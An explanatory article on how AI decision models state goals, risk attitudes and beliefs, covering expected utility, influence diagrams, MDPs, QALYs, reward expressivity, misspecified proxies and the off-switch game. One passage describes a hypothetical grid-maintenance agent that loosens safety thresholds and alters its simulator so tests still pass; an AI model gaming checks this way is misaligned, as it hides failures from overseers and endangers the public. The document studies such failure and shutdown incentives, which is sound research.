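# Explicit Goals, Risk Tolerances and Beliefs in AI Decision Models

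## What a decision model states, and what a black-box policy leaves unstated

A decision model is a written description of a choice. It lists the actions open to an agent, the states the world may be in, the probability of each state and the value of each outcome. A program called a solver then computes an action from these entries. In artificial intelligence, such models let a designer set, read and change an agent's goals, attitude to risk and beliefs separately. The method comes from decision analysis, a discipline that developed in the 1960s to help people and organisations with hard choices.

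Unlike decision models, many AI systems do not state their goals, beliefs or attitude to risk separately. A language model, for example, is a trained neural network, and no line in it specifies its goal or its estimate of a risk. Such a system is a black-box policy, where a policy is any rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A language model's developers choose its training reward, but the reward does not determine which goal the network learns, so people have to infer that goal from the model's behaviour.

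### The parts of a decision model

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's computers and a software update arrives. The agent can apply the update now or hand the decision to a human. Applying a sound update is worth $100,000, and applying a faulty one costs $1 million. Handing over the decision is worth $40,000 whether or not the update is sound, perhaps because the human tests the update first, which catches any fault but takes time. The agent gives the update a 95% chance of being sound.

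| | Update sound (probability 0.95) | Update faulty (probability 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hand over | 40 | 40 |

The rows are the actions and the columns are the states. The probabilities in the column headings are the agent's beliefs. The numbers in the cells are utilities: a utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers the action with the higher expected number. For an action $a$ and states $s$, that expected number is

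$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

The solver only has to compare two expected values here. Applying the update has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 95 − 50 = 45, slightly more than the 40 for handing over, so the agent applies the update.

The 0.05 is a subjective probability. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) defines this as a degree of belief that depends on the information at hand. An engineer can therefore assign a probability to an update that nobody has installed before, and revise it when test results come in.

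Risk attitude has no row or column of its own because it is part of the utilities. In the standard example, given by Henrion and colleagues, a risk-averse person prefers a certain 500 dollars to an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing, though both have the same average. The update table counts every thousand dollars lost as one unit of utility, however large the total loss, so it describes a risk-neutral agent, for which only the average matters. To make the agent more cautious, a designer can give large losses more than proportional weight. If a formula with one adjustable number sets that weight, people can read the number as the agent's risk setting.

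The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem best known in the form John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the agent does. Henrion and colleagues stress that these conditions are a standard for good decisions and a poor description of how people behave. They also describe the practical appeal as divide and conquer. Nobody has to judge directly whether the agent should apply the update, because one person can estimate the fault rate, another can estimate the cost of an outage, and the calculation combines the two estimates.

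### Drawing the model as an influence diagram

Tables of probabilities and utilities quickly become unmanageable as propositions are added. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, gives the example of a robot that keeps track of only 50 yes-or-no propositions. These combine into 2<sup>50</sup> possible worlds, over a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot must store a probability and a utility for each one.

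An influence diagram is a more economical notation. It is a graph with rectangles for decisions, ovals for uncertain quantities and a diamond for the utility. An arrow into an oval or into the diamond marks dependence. An arrow into a rectangle marks information: the agent will know that quantity when it decides. With square brackets for the rectangle, round ones for the oval and angle brackets for the diamond, the update example looks like this:

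```
[ Apply or hand over ] --------> < Utility >
                                     ^
                                     |
                        ( Update sound or faulty )
```

The missing arrow from the oval to the rectangle matters as much as the two arrows in the diagram, because it means the agent has to choose before it learns whether the update is sound. If that arrow were added, the agent would apply sound updates and hand over faulty ones, raising the expected value from 45 to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97.

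Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, do the same in a larger case. A chemical has economic benefits but may cause cancer, and the choice is to ban it, restrict it or permit it. A restriction costs 1 million dollars in substitute processes and a ban costs 5 million. The cancer cost depends on that choice, on how many people are exposed and on how carcinogenic the chemical is. When exposure and carcinogenic activity are both uncertain, the best choice is to restrict the chemical, at an expected cost of 2.2 million dollars. The analyst then adds an arrow from carcinogenic activity to the decision, which means the activity is known before the choice is made. The best plan becomes to permit an inactive chemical, restrict a moderately active one and ban a very active one, and the expected cost falls to 1.1 million. A test of carcinogenic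 activity is therefore worth at most the difference, 1.1 million dollars.

Missing arrows between uncertain quantities also reduce storage. If two symptoms depend on a disease but are independent of each other once the disease is known, the model can store the probability of each symptom given the disease instead of a table of their combinations.

### Decisions that repeat

The update example ends after one choice, but a real agent would face another update next week, and today's action may change what it finds then. A Markov decision process, or MDP, covers such cases. It consists of states, actions, a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, an immediate utility $u(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The word "Markov" stands for the assumption that the next state depends on the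 present state and action and on nothing earlier. The assumption saves a great deal: 100 states over ten steps make 100<sup>10</sup> possible histories, while a transition rule that stays the same over time needs only a 100-by-100 table for each action. The solver looks for the value $V$ of each state that satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\,u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The extra terms can reverse a decision. Suppose one such update arrives every week and the discount factor is 0.9. If no week affects the next, always applying is worth 45 / (1 − 0.9) = 450 and always handing over is worth 400, so the agent applies, as before. But if a faulty update also retires the machine permanently, ending all later gains, and the human catches every fault, the value of always applying satisfies $V = 45 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times V$, so it is about 310. Handing over is still worth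 400, so the agent should now hand over, even though every number in the original table is the same.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. Often the agent sees only indirect evidence of it, such as error logs when an earlier update may have left a hidden fault. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the states, revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and uses it to choose an action. In an influence diagram, the arrow into the decision comes from the log rather than the fault.

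*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that even with the POMDP's simplifications, exact solutions are usually intractable, so practical solvers look only a few steps ahead or approximate the probabilities and expected utilities. The solver is therefore a part of the model that deserves inspection too, because an agent with exactly the right goals and beliefs can still act badly as a result of these approximations.

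### A stored utility function and an as-if one

People often speak of an AI system's "utility function" without settling whether the system contains one, and expected utility theory doesn't settle this either. The theory constrains which action a rational agent takes, given its beliefs and desires, but not the process that produces the action. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* emphasises this point, arguing that habits, plans and rules of thumb can all be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, and that an agent that calculated before every step would often do worse because calculation takes time and effort.

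Two different controllers could handle the update problem. The first stores the table and computes its choice from it. The second stores only a rule to apply the update if the probability of a fault, *p*, is below 5.45%. That threshold comes from the table, because applying the update has a higher expected utility than handing over when 100 − 1,100*p* exceeds 40, which means *p* is below 60/1,100. The two controllers act alike on every update with these payoffs, so an observer could truthfully describe both as maximising the same expected utility.

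The first controller is easier to update when circumstances change. Suppose the company signs a contract that raises the cost of an outage to 1,500. A designer edits one cell in the first controller, and the solver recalculates the policy. The second controller's rule doesn't include the payoffs, so somebody has to find them elsewhere and work out that the threshold should now be 3.75%. If a third action becomes available, such as applying the update to half the machines, the rule can't be used to decide when to take it.

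Anyone can read the first controller's utility function directly, but the second's has to be inferred from its choices. Some philosophers would object that this contrast is superficial. On a preference-based view, having a utility function just means having a suitable pattern of preferences, so the second controller has one as fully as the first. A designer who accepts this view still has to reconstruct that function case by case, and can do so only as far as the controller's choices are consistent.

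### What the choice to hand over conceals

A trained network is in a worse position than the one-line rule, since it does not even display a threshold. Imagine that a black-box agent meets the update from the example and hands over. Its designers had expected it to apply. At least three departures from the intended settings would explain what they saw:

| Setting | Fault probability | Value of a faulty update | Risk attitude | Worth of applying | Choice |
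|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0.05 | −1,000 | neutral | 45 | apply |
| Faults seem likelier | 0.10 | −1,000 | neutral | −10 | hand over |
| Outages weigh more | 0.05 | −1,500 | neutral | 20 | hand over |
| Risk counts against an action | 0.05 | −1,000 | averse | about 4.5 | hand over |

The last row uses an exponential utility function with a risk tolerance of 1,000, at which the agent values the whole gamble no more than a sure 4.5. In a decision model, a reader could see which row applies by looking at the entries. An observer who sees only the agent's act could not tell, because all three departures produce the same one. Each needs a different repair: better data about faults, a corrected outage cost or a higher risk tolerance.

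More observations can distinguish the three agents if they are well chosen. If all the stakes are a tenth as large, applying yields 10 or −100 and handing over yields 4. The risk-averse agent now applies, because its risk aversion matters little for a gamble this small, which it values at about 4.2. The other two still hand over. If the stakes return to their original size but a fault costs 1,000 in customer refunds and causes no outage, the agent that overweights outages applies and the one that overestimates faults does not. Two tests are enough here only because there are three candidates. A real policy could mix all three in any proportion, or follow a rule the table doesn't include, such as deferring to humans whenever one is available.

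*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) presents a formal method for inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions. The method models the agent's choice as an influence diagram, assumes that the agent chooses rationally, and computes what its action reveals. In the paper's example, an analyst sees that Iraq has bought anthrax and estimates the probability that the American vaccine works, given that Iraq may have tested the vaccine and the United States has not. The inference works because the analyst has already specified Iraq's aims in the diagram, and because the method assumes that all parties start from the same prior probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Milch and Koller acknowledge that their assumptions about beliefs are open to dispute, and they mention an extension that would also infer preferences. Nobody can fill in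 the diagram with the same confidence for a neural network whose goals are in question.

### From decision analysis to AI

The term "decision analysis" dates from 1963, and Stanford University became a centre for the subject. Howard and Matheson describe it as a discipline for representing a decision formally and transparently, and they warn against confusing it with its tools, since most of the work is finding the right problem. The influence diagram arose because researchers at SRI International, a Californian research institute under contract to the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted to describe a decision to a computer that could then do part of the analysis. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s. The original paper circulated as a technical report from 1981, and Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recounts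 that no archival journal published it until 2005.

AI researchers had meanwhile tried probabilities and dropped them. Early diagnostic programs used Bayes' rule, sometimes very successfully. One averaged over 90% correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, compared with 65 to 80% for expert physicians. But the method seemed to require too many numbers and too many unrealistic independence assumptions, and in the 1970s expert systems built from if-then rules replaced it. The best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections. Its rules used "certainty factors" and no prior probabilities, which seemed to avoid a hard problem. Henrion and colleagues point out that MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally common before seeing the evidence, though diseases can differ in frequency by orders of magnitude. The program therefore relied on a false belief that its code never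 stated. They also write that in rule-based systems the utility model, which represents preferences, is "only implicit or absent".

Interest in explicit models returned in the 1980s. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, used decision theory to examine whether a rule from MYCIN was worth following. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988), in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed decision-theoretic work in AI more broadly and presented influence diagrams to AI researchers. Papers disagree about how much the diagrams changed the field. *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* credits them with a substantial impact. *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* describes only a mild impact on automated reasoning, where research came to focus on Bayesian networks, which represent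 beliefs without decisions or utilities.

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has revived the question of what utility function to give a decision model. Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI designers cannot, because they have to specify what their agents maximise and, to some extent, how those agents form beliefs. He finds most proposals about the goals of a hypothetical superintelligent AI too high-level to evaluate, and would rather start from restricted settings with well-defined computational problems and build up. He also takes seriously the idea that designers might skip probabilistic beliefs and search directly for the policies that work best, but he replies that in sufficiently complex environments it sometimes helps enormously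 to separate forming beliefs from making decisions based on them.

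## Writing goals as a utility function

The agent in the update example applies the update because the loss from a faulty one is 1,000. If the loss were above 1,100, handing over would have the higher expected value, so a designer has to be able to defend the figure. Decision analysts break the outcome into attributes, which are measurable things that somebody cares about, and build the number from separate judgements about each one instead of asking anyone for it outright.

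### Building the loss from its parts

The designer first lists what separates a good outcome from a bad one. A faulty update stops the machines, which then need repair, so the list has two entries, outage and repair. In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) recommends a list that is complete but counts nothing twice. If the hourly cost of an outage already includes lost sales, listing them separately would make the agent too cautious. Leaving an attribute off the list would make the agent not cautious enough, because the solver would give that attribute no weight.

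Each attribute then needs a measure, such as hours for the outage and dollars for the repair. If an attribute has no natural unit, as with a company's reputation, a designer can construct a scale, like a rating from one to five stars.

The third step is to score each measure from 0 to 100. In the update example, a 20-hour outage scores 0 and no outage scores 100. A repair bill of $200,000 scores 0 and no bill scores 100. Scoring the levels in between takes judgement, because equal improvements need not earn equal points. In Morton's house-purchase example, a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000 earns the buyer 50 points, but a cut from £160,000 to £120,000 earns only about 30. The update example does give equal improvements equal points, so a ten-hour outage scores 50.

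A point on one scale is still not worth the same as a point on the other, so the designer needs weights to convert between them. Morton regards "how important is this criterion?" as a meaningless question, since nobody can say whether money matters more than lives until they know how much money and how many lives. Swing weighting specifies the amounts. The designer asks the company's managers to imagine the worst level of everything, a 20-hour outage and a repair bill of 200, and to choose which they would remove first. If they choose the outage, its swing from worst to best gets a weight of 1. The designer then asks how long an outage would be exactly as bad as the repair bill. If the managers answer five hours, the bill is a quarter as bad as the full outage and gets a weight of 0.25. Five hours of outage are then as bad as a bill of 200, so each hour is equivalent to a cost of 40.

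The last step combines the scores. In the additive form, the value of an outcome $a$ is

$$v(a) = \sum_j w_j\,v_j(a),$$

where $v_j(a)$ is its score on attribute $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight. A faulty update scores 0 and a sound one scores 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125. Since the 20-hour swing covers 100 points and is worth 800, a point is worth 8, and the gap of 125 points is worth 1,000. The same sum in dollars is 20 × 40 + 200.

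The agent's decision depends on the managers' answer of five hours. If they had said four, an hour would be worth −50, the loss would be 1,200, and applying the update would be worth 95 − 60 = 35, so the agent would hand over.

Weights also depend on the range of each scale. If no outage could last longer than five hours, removing the worst outage would be worth 200, the same as removing the repair bill, so the two weights should be equal. A designer who kept the old weights with the new range would price an hour of outage at 160, four times what the managers think it costs.

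### When the parts can be added

Adding the scores assumes that an hour of outage is equally bad whatever the repair bill. This is an example of preferential independence, which means that people can value a change in one attribute without knowing the level of the others. It fails in Morton's example of a house buyer who wants a park nearby and a swimming pool, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Adding separate points for each would overrate a house that has both. The remedy is to replace the two attributes with what the buyer really wants, which is somewhere to exercise.

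Gambles require a stronger condition. An additive utility function is correct only if the agent cares about the probabilities for each attribute separately and is indifferent to which outcomes occur together. Suppose a 20-hour outage costs 800 and a repair bill is 200. The first gamble is an even chance of both losses or neither, and the second is an even chance of the outage alone or the bill alone. Both have an expected loss of 500, so an additive agent is indifferent between them. A company that would go bankrupt at a loss of 900 should strongly prefer the second gamble, where it can lose at most 800. For that company, the designer needs a term for the combination or a risk-averse utility for the total loss.

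The questions used to set swing weights compare outcomes that are certain, so they don't reveal such concerns. The standard gamble includes risk. The designer asks a manager to compare handing over for certain with a gamble between the best outcome, a sound update applied at once (100), and the worst, a faulty one (−1,000). The designer then finds the probability *p* of the best outcome at which the manager is indifferent between the two options. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of handing over is *p*.

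The table's value of 40 corresponds to *p* = 1,040/1,100, or about 0.945. The remaining 5.45% is the agent's threshold for handing over. A manager who answers 0.97 in effect values the handover at 67 on the table's scale, and an agent with that entry would hand over. The answer doesn't show whether the manager thinks the human's check is worth more or just dislikes the gamble. Morton adds that many people find such questions confusing and irrelevant, and aren't comfortable enough with probabilities to answer them. A designer who uses swing weights instead for that reason assumes that the managers are risk-neutral on the value scale.

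### Published utilities: the quality-adjusted life year

Britain's National Health Service decides which medicines to pay for partly by using published utilities. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes the assessments, and its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes the calculation. Patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about five aspects of their health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set converts their answers into a utility, where 0 is dead and 1 is perfect health. Multiplying the utility by time gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Morton explains that the two must be multiplied because a weighted sum would give credit for good health that lasts no time. NICE then divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings.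 In April 2026, NICE began to apply a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026).

The utilities come from the public. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults about 102 health states. They used the time trade-off, which measures how much life a person would give up to avoid ill health. Someone who is indifferent between 1.25 years in a given state and one year in full health gives that state a utility of 0.8. Each participant valued ten states, according to the plain-language summary *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, and the worst state received a utility of −0.567, meaning it was rated worse than being dead.

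Disability advocates have opposed QALYs for decades. The National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), a report by a US federal agency, relays the advocate Ari Ne'eman's explanation of the objection. If a mobility impairment lowers utility by 0.5, a drug that adds ten years of life yields 5 QALYs for a person with the impairment and 10 for a person in full health. The council also criticises the questionnaire. In its older version, the worst answer on mobility is "confined to bed", and no answer fits someone who cannot walk but gets about in a wheelchair. The council asked Congress to ban the use of QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes.

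The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American nonprofit that uses QALYs to judge drug prices, replied that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate, but that discarding measures of quality of life means ignoring what patients report about their own lives. Another response is to supplement the QALY with a measure called equal value of life years gained, which gives every added year the same value whatever the patient's health. DREDF, a disability rights organisation that had helped to develop the council's report, argues in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using the QALY breaks the law even with this supplement.

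The dispute is hard to settle because one utility does two jobs. It measures how much a patient gains when a treatment relieves the condition, and also how much an added year with the condition is worth. Raising it helps with the second and hurts with the first. NICE's switch to the new value set illustrates this. In a sample of 39 past decisions, the new utilities increased total QALYs both for patients on the new treatment and for those on the alternative, probably because life in ill health now counted for more. The effect on cost-effectiveness depended on what the medicine does:

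| Medicines | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, no effect on length of life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last row covers only 11 results, and NICE warns against generalising from it. But NICE accepts that people with some disabling conditions, such as multiple sclerosis, could lose out. It defends the change as more accurately reflecting what the public values, and promises to train its committees to use the flexibility they already have. NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

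No single utility value can both count disabled lives fully and score treatments for disability highly. The equal-value measure partly separates these two aims. NICE uses a different correction, multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients lose a large amount or share of their future health to a condition. The council does not object to explicit weights as such, and one of the alternatives it favours is multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes swing weighting.

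### Merging several people's trade-offs

An AI agent may also have to serve people who disagree about trade-offs. Conitzer proposes asking each of them for exchange rates, since nobody could rank every situation that a self-driving car might meet. A person might say that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another. If a person says that one unit of A is worth *x* units of B or *z* units of C, and that one unit of B is worth *y* units of C, the answers are consistent only if *z* = *x* × *y*. A manager who thinks an hour of outage is as bad as 20 hours of staff time, and an hour of staff time is as bad as 2 customer complaints, should equate an hour of outage with 40 complaints. If she says 60, no set of values per unit fits all three answers.

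Merging managers' rates can create inconsistency even when each manager is consistent. Suppose one manager's rates for *x*, *y* and *z* are 1, 1 and 1, and another's are 3, 3 and 9. The averages are 2, 2 and 5, but *z* should equal *x* × *y*, which is 4. Geometric means, which multiply the two answers and take the square root, give about 1.73, 1.73 and 3. These are always consistent, but one person can shift them a long way by exaggerating. Medians resist exaggeration but can be inconsistent. For example, rates of (1, 1, 1), (1, 3, 3) and (3, 1, 3) have medians of 1, 1 and 3.

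The scheme assumes that the value of saving two patients is the sum of the values of saving each. The designer assumed the same linearity when multiplying 40 by 20 to put a value on the outage. That assumption would be wrong if customers tolerated a short outage but left during a long one. Conitzer acknowledges that the framework has significant limitations and treats it as a starting point for other frameworks that might drop linearity.

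### Limits and priorities in place of weights

Some designers would rather not put a price on an outage at all. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, writes preferences as probabilities of outcomes. More familiar options are hard constraints and strict priority orderings. A hard constraint removes actions before the solver compares the rest, for example any action with more than a 1% chance of an outage. A strict priority ordering compares actions on outage risk first and considers money only to break ties. If the human reviewer catches every fault, the three approaches give these choices:

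| Probability of a fault | Weighted sum | Outage risk of at most 1% | Outage risk first, then money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | hand over | hand over | hand over |
| 2% | apply | hand over | hand over |
| 0.5% | apply | apply | hand over |

At a fault probability of 2%, applying is worth 78 and handing over is worth 40, so following the constraint gives up 38. That may be reasonable if the designer distrusts the estimated loss of 1,000, which the constraint doesn't use. But the constraint still relies on the fault probability, and it treats 0.9% and 1.1% as entirely different cases. If the reviewer also sometimes misses faults, every action may exceed the limit, leaving the solver with nothing to choose from.

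The priority ordering is more extreme because any reduction in outage risk, however small, outweighs any amount of money. Since two computed risks are rarely equal, money almost never affects the choice. The standard gamble does not work for such an agent, which would refuse any gamble with a nonzero chance of an outage. This violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no utility function can represent the ordering exactly. A very large penalty can approximate it. With an outage at −1,000,000, the agent can still accept some outage risk for money, but it applies the update only if the fault probability is below about 0.006%.

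### Rewards attached to each step

When decisions repeat, designers usually assign a utility to each step, such as $u(s,a)$ in an MDP. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical feedback, researchers call this utility a reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Many researchers in the field accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

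Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards in finite environments. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state includes only the agent's position.

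Another of their examples carries over to software updates. Suppose an agent visits a main server and then its backup, and should update exactly one of them so that a single fault can't stop both. Two policies are acceptable, updating only the main server and updating only the backup. The total reward for updating both plus the total for updating neither must equal the sum of the totals for the two acceptable policies, because each side contains the same four rewards:

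| | Main server | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Update both | reward for updating | reward for updating |
| Update neither | reward for leaving | reward for leaving |
| Main server only | reward for updating | reward for leaving |
| Backup only | reward for leaving | reward for updating |

The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the other two. If they tie for the best total, all four policies tie. Preferential independence fails again here because the value of updating the backup depends on what happened to the main server.

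A designer can often repair this by enlarging the state. If the state at the backup includes whether the main server has the update, the reward can depend on the combination. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample by constructing the state differently. It also disputes the force of another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, but both policies produce the same experience, and a preference between them violates one of the assumptions under which the hypothesis holds.

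Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would run into the problem, because random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people want. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express broad classes of task.

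A designer with a complete model of a finite environment can check in advance whether a reward can express a particular task. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that turns the task into linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it computes how often each one visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the others. The check's reliability depends on how well the designer knows the environment where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward suits them all.

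## When the written goals are incomplete or wrong

Suppose a faulty update also causes outsiders a loss of 500, perhaps because the company's customers lose a day's work, and nobody wrote that down. The true loss is 1,500, so applying the update is worth 95 − 75 = 20, half as much as handing over. The agent still computes 45 and applies the update. Nobody could detect the mistake from the model alone, because the solver has correctly maximised the values in the table.

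The omission causes a loss of 20 per update here, and the loss can't be much larger while the agent has only two actions. An agent with many actions could do far more harm, since some of those actions will look good precisely because they shift losses onto outsiders.

### How much harm an omission can do

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that keeps changing the world to increase an incomplete utility function, called a proxy. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person's true utility rises with each one. The proxy leaves out at least one attribute. All attributes draw on a shared resource, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

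Their example is a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a true utility of 16, and the designers write down only revenue and engagement as goals. As the system raises these two, true utility can climb to 20, with every attribute at 5. But the sum of revenue and engagement can still rise, so the system continues until the attributes reach about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. True utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

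Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. That lowest value may still be tolerable, as in the recommender, where pushing diversity below zero would free no attention.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Write $U(s)$ for the true utility of a state $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the requirement that the state is feasible. The key condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set

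$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than $u$. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. If the compactness condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise without this guaranteed decline.

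Suppose, for example, that the company's interests $x$ contribute $1 - e^{-x}$ to utility and outsiders' interests $y$ contribute $1 - e^{-y}$, so each extra unit adds less than the one before, and that $x + y$ can be at most 0. At $x = y = 0$, total utility is 0. An agent that counts only $x$ moves to $x = 1$, $y = -1$, where the total is about −1.1, and later to $x = 3$, $y = -3$, where it is about −18.1. The total would keep falling unless $y$ had a lower bound.

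The theorem's model rules out attributes that support each other, which limits where the result applies. A company that harms outsiders often loses customers, so an agent that counts only revenue has some reason to avoid harming outsiders. Such links make it less dangerous to leave an attribute out of the written goals, but a designer can't rely on them without knowing which attributes were left out.

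Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody has listed the omitted attributes. The second is for people to rewrite the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. Utility then keeps rising for a while if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and lets them make the corrections.

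Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed goal safe. They imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a reward for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch this failure after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Their lower bound has the form

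$$\text{bits needed} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,\varepsilon).$$

Here $p$ is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. The value $v$ is the lowest that counts as safe, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value that results from optimising a random goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how different a coin with probability $v$ of heads is from one with probability $\varepsilon$. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to provide for many.

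With $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But their theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others, so a designer who learns that one blackout is terrible learns nothing about a slightly different blackout. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but still assume that the groups are independent of each other. Real values are more regular, which is why a designer can value thousands of different outages with the single figure of 40 per hour. The theorem therefore supports their claim that the danger exists more strongly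 than it supports their view of how large it is.

### Making the agent uncertain about its goal

The main reply to these results is to stop treating the written utility function as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent starts with a probability for each possible true utility function and updates it based on how likely a designer with that utility function would have been to write the given one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption behind this update, which is that designers tend to choose a written function that leads to good results, by their true standards, in the environment they have in mind.

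Suppose the designer wrote 1,000 while thinking of internal machines, whose faults never reach outsiders. The designer would have written the same figure whether or not they cared about outsiders, so the figure is no evidence of whether they did. When the agent encounters a machine that serves customers, its estimates of the loss vary widely, and it plans to avoid such situations.

Uncertainty doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward acts exactly as if the average reward were certain. Suppose the update agent thinks the loss is 1,000 with probability 0.8 and 3,000 with probability 0.2. It behaves as if the loss were 1,400, unless it can ask:

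| | Loss is 1,000 (probability 0.8) | Loss is 3,000 (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 45 | −55 | 25 |
| Hand over | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ask about the loss, then choose | 45 | 40 | 44 |

Asking is worth $4,000 more than handing over at once, so the agent should ask if the question costs less than that. The human only needs to know how bad a fault would be, not whether the update is sound.

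Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. In their off-switch game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human who may switch it off. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know the value $U$ of its planned action, and being off is worth 0. A rational human stops the action exactly when $U$ is negative, so the gain from waiting is

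$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the update agent, applying the update is worth 5 more than handing over if the loss is 1,000 and 95 less if it is 3,000. Even if the agent is 98% sure that the loss is 1,000, it prefers to wait so that the human can stop it, because applying immediately is worth 3 relative to handing over and waiting is worth 4.9.

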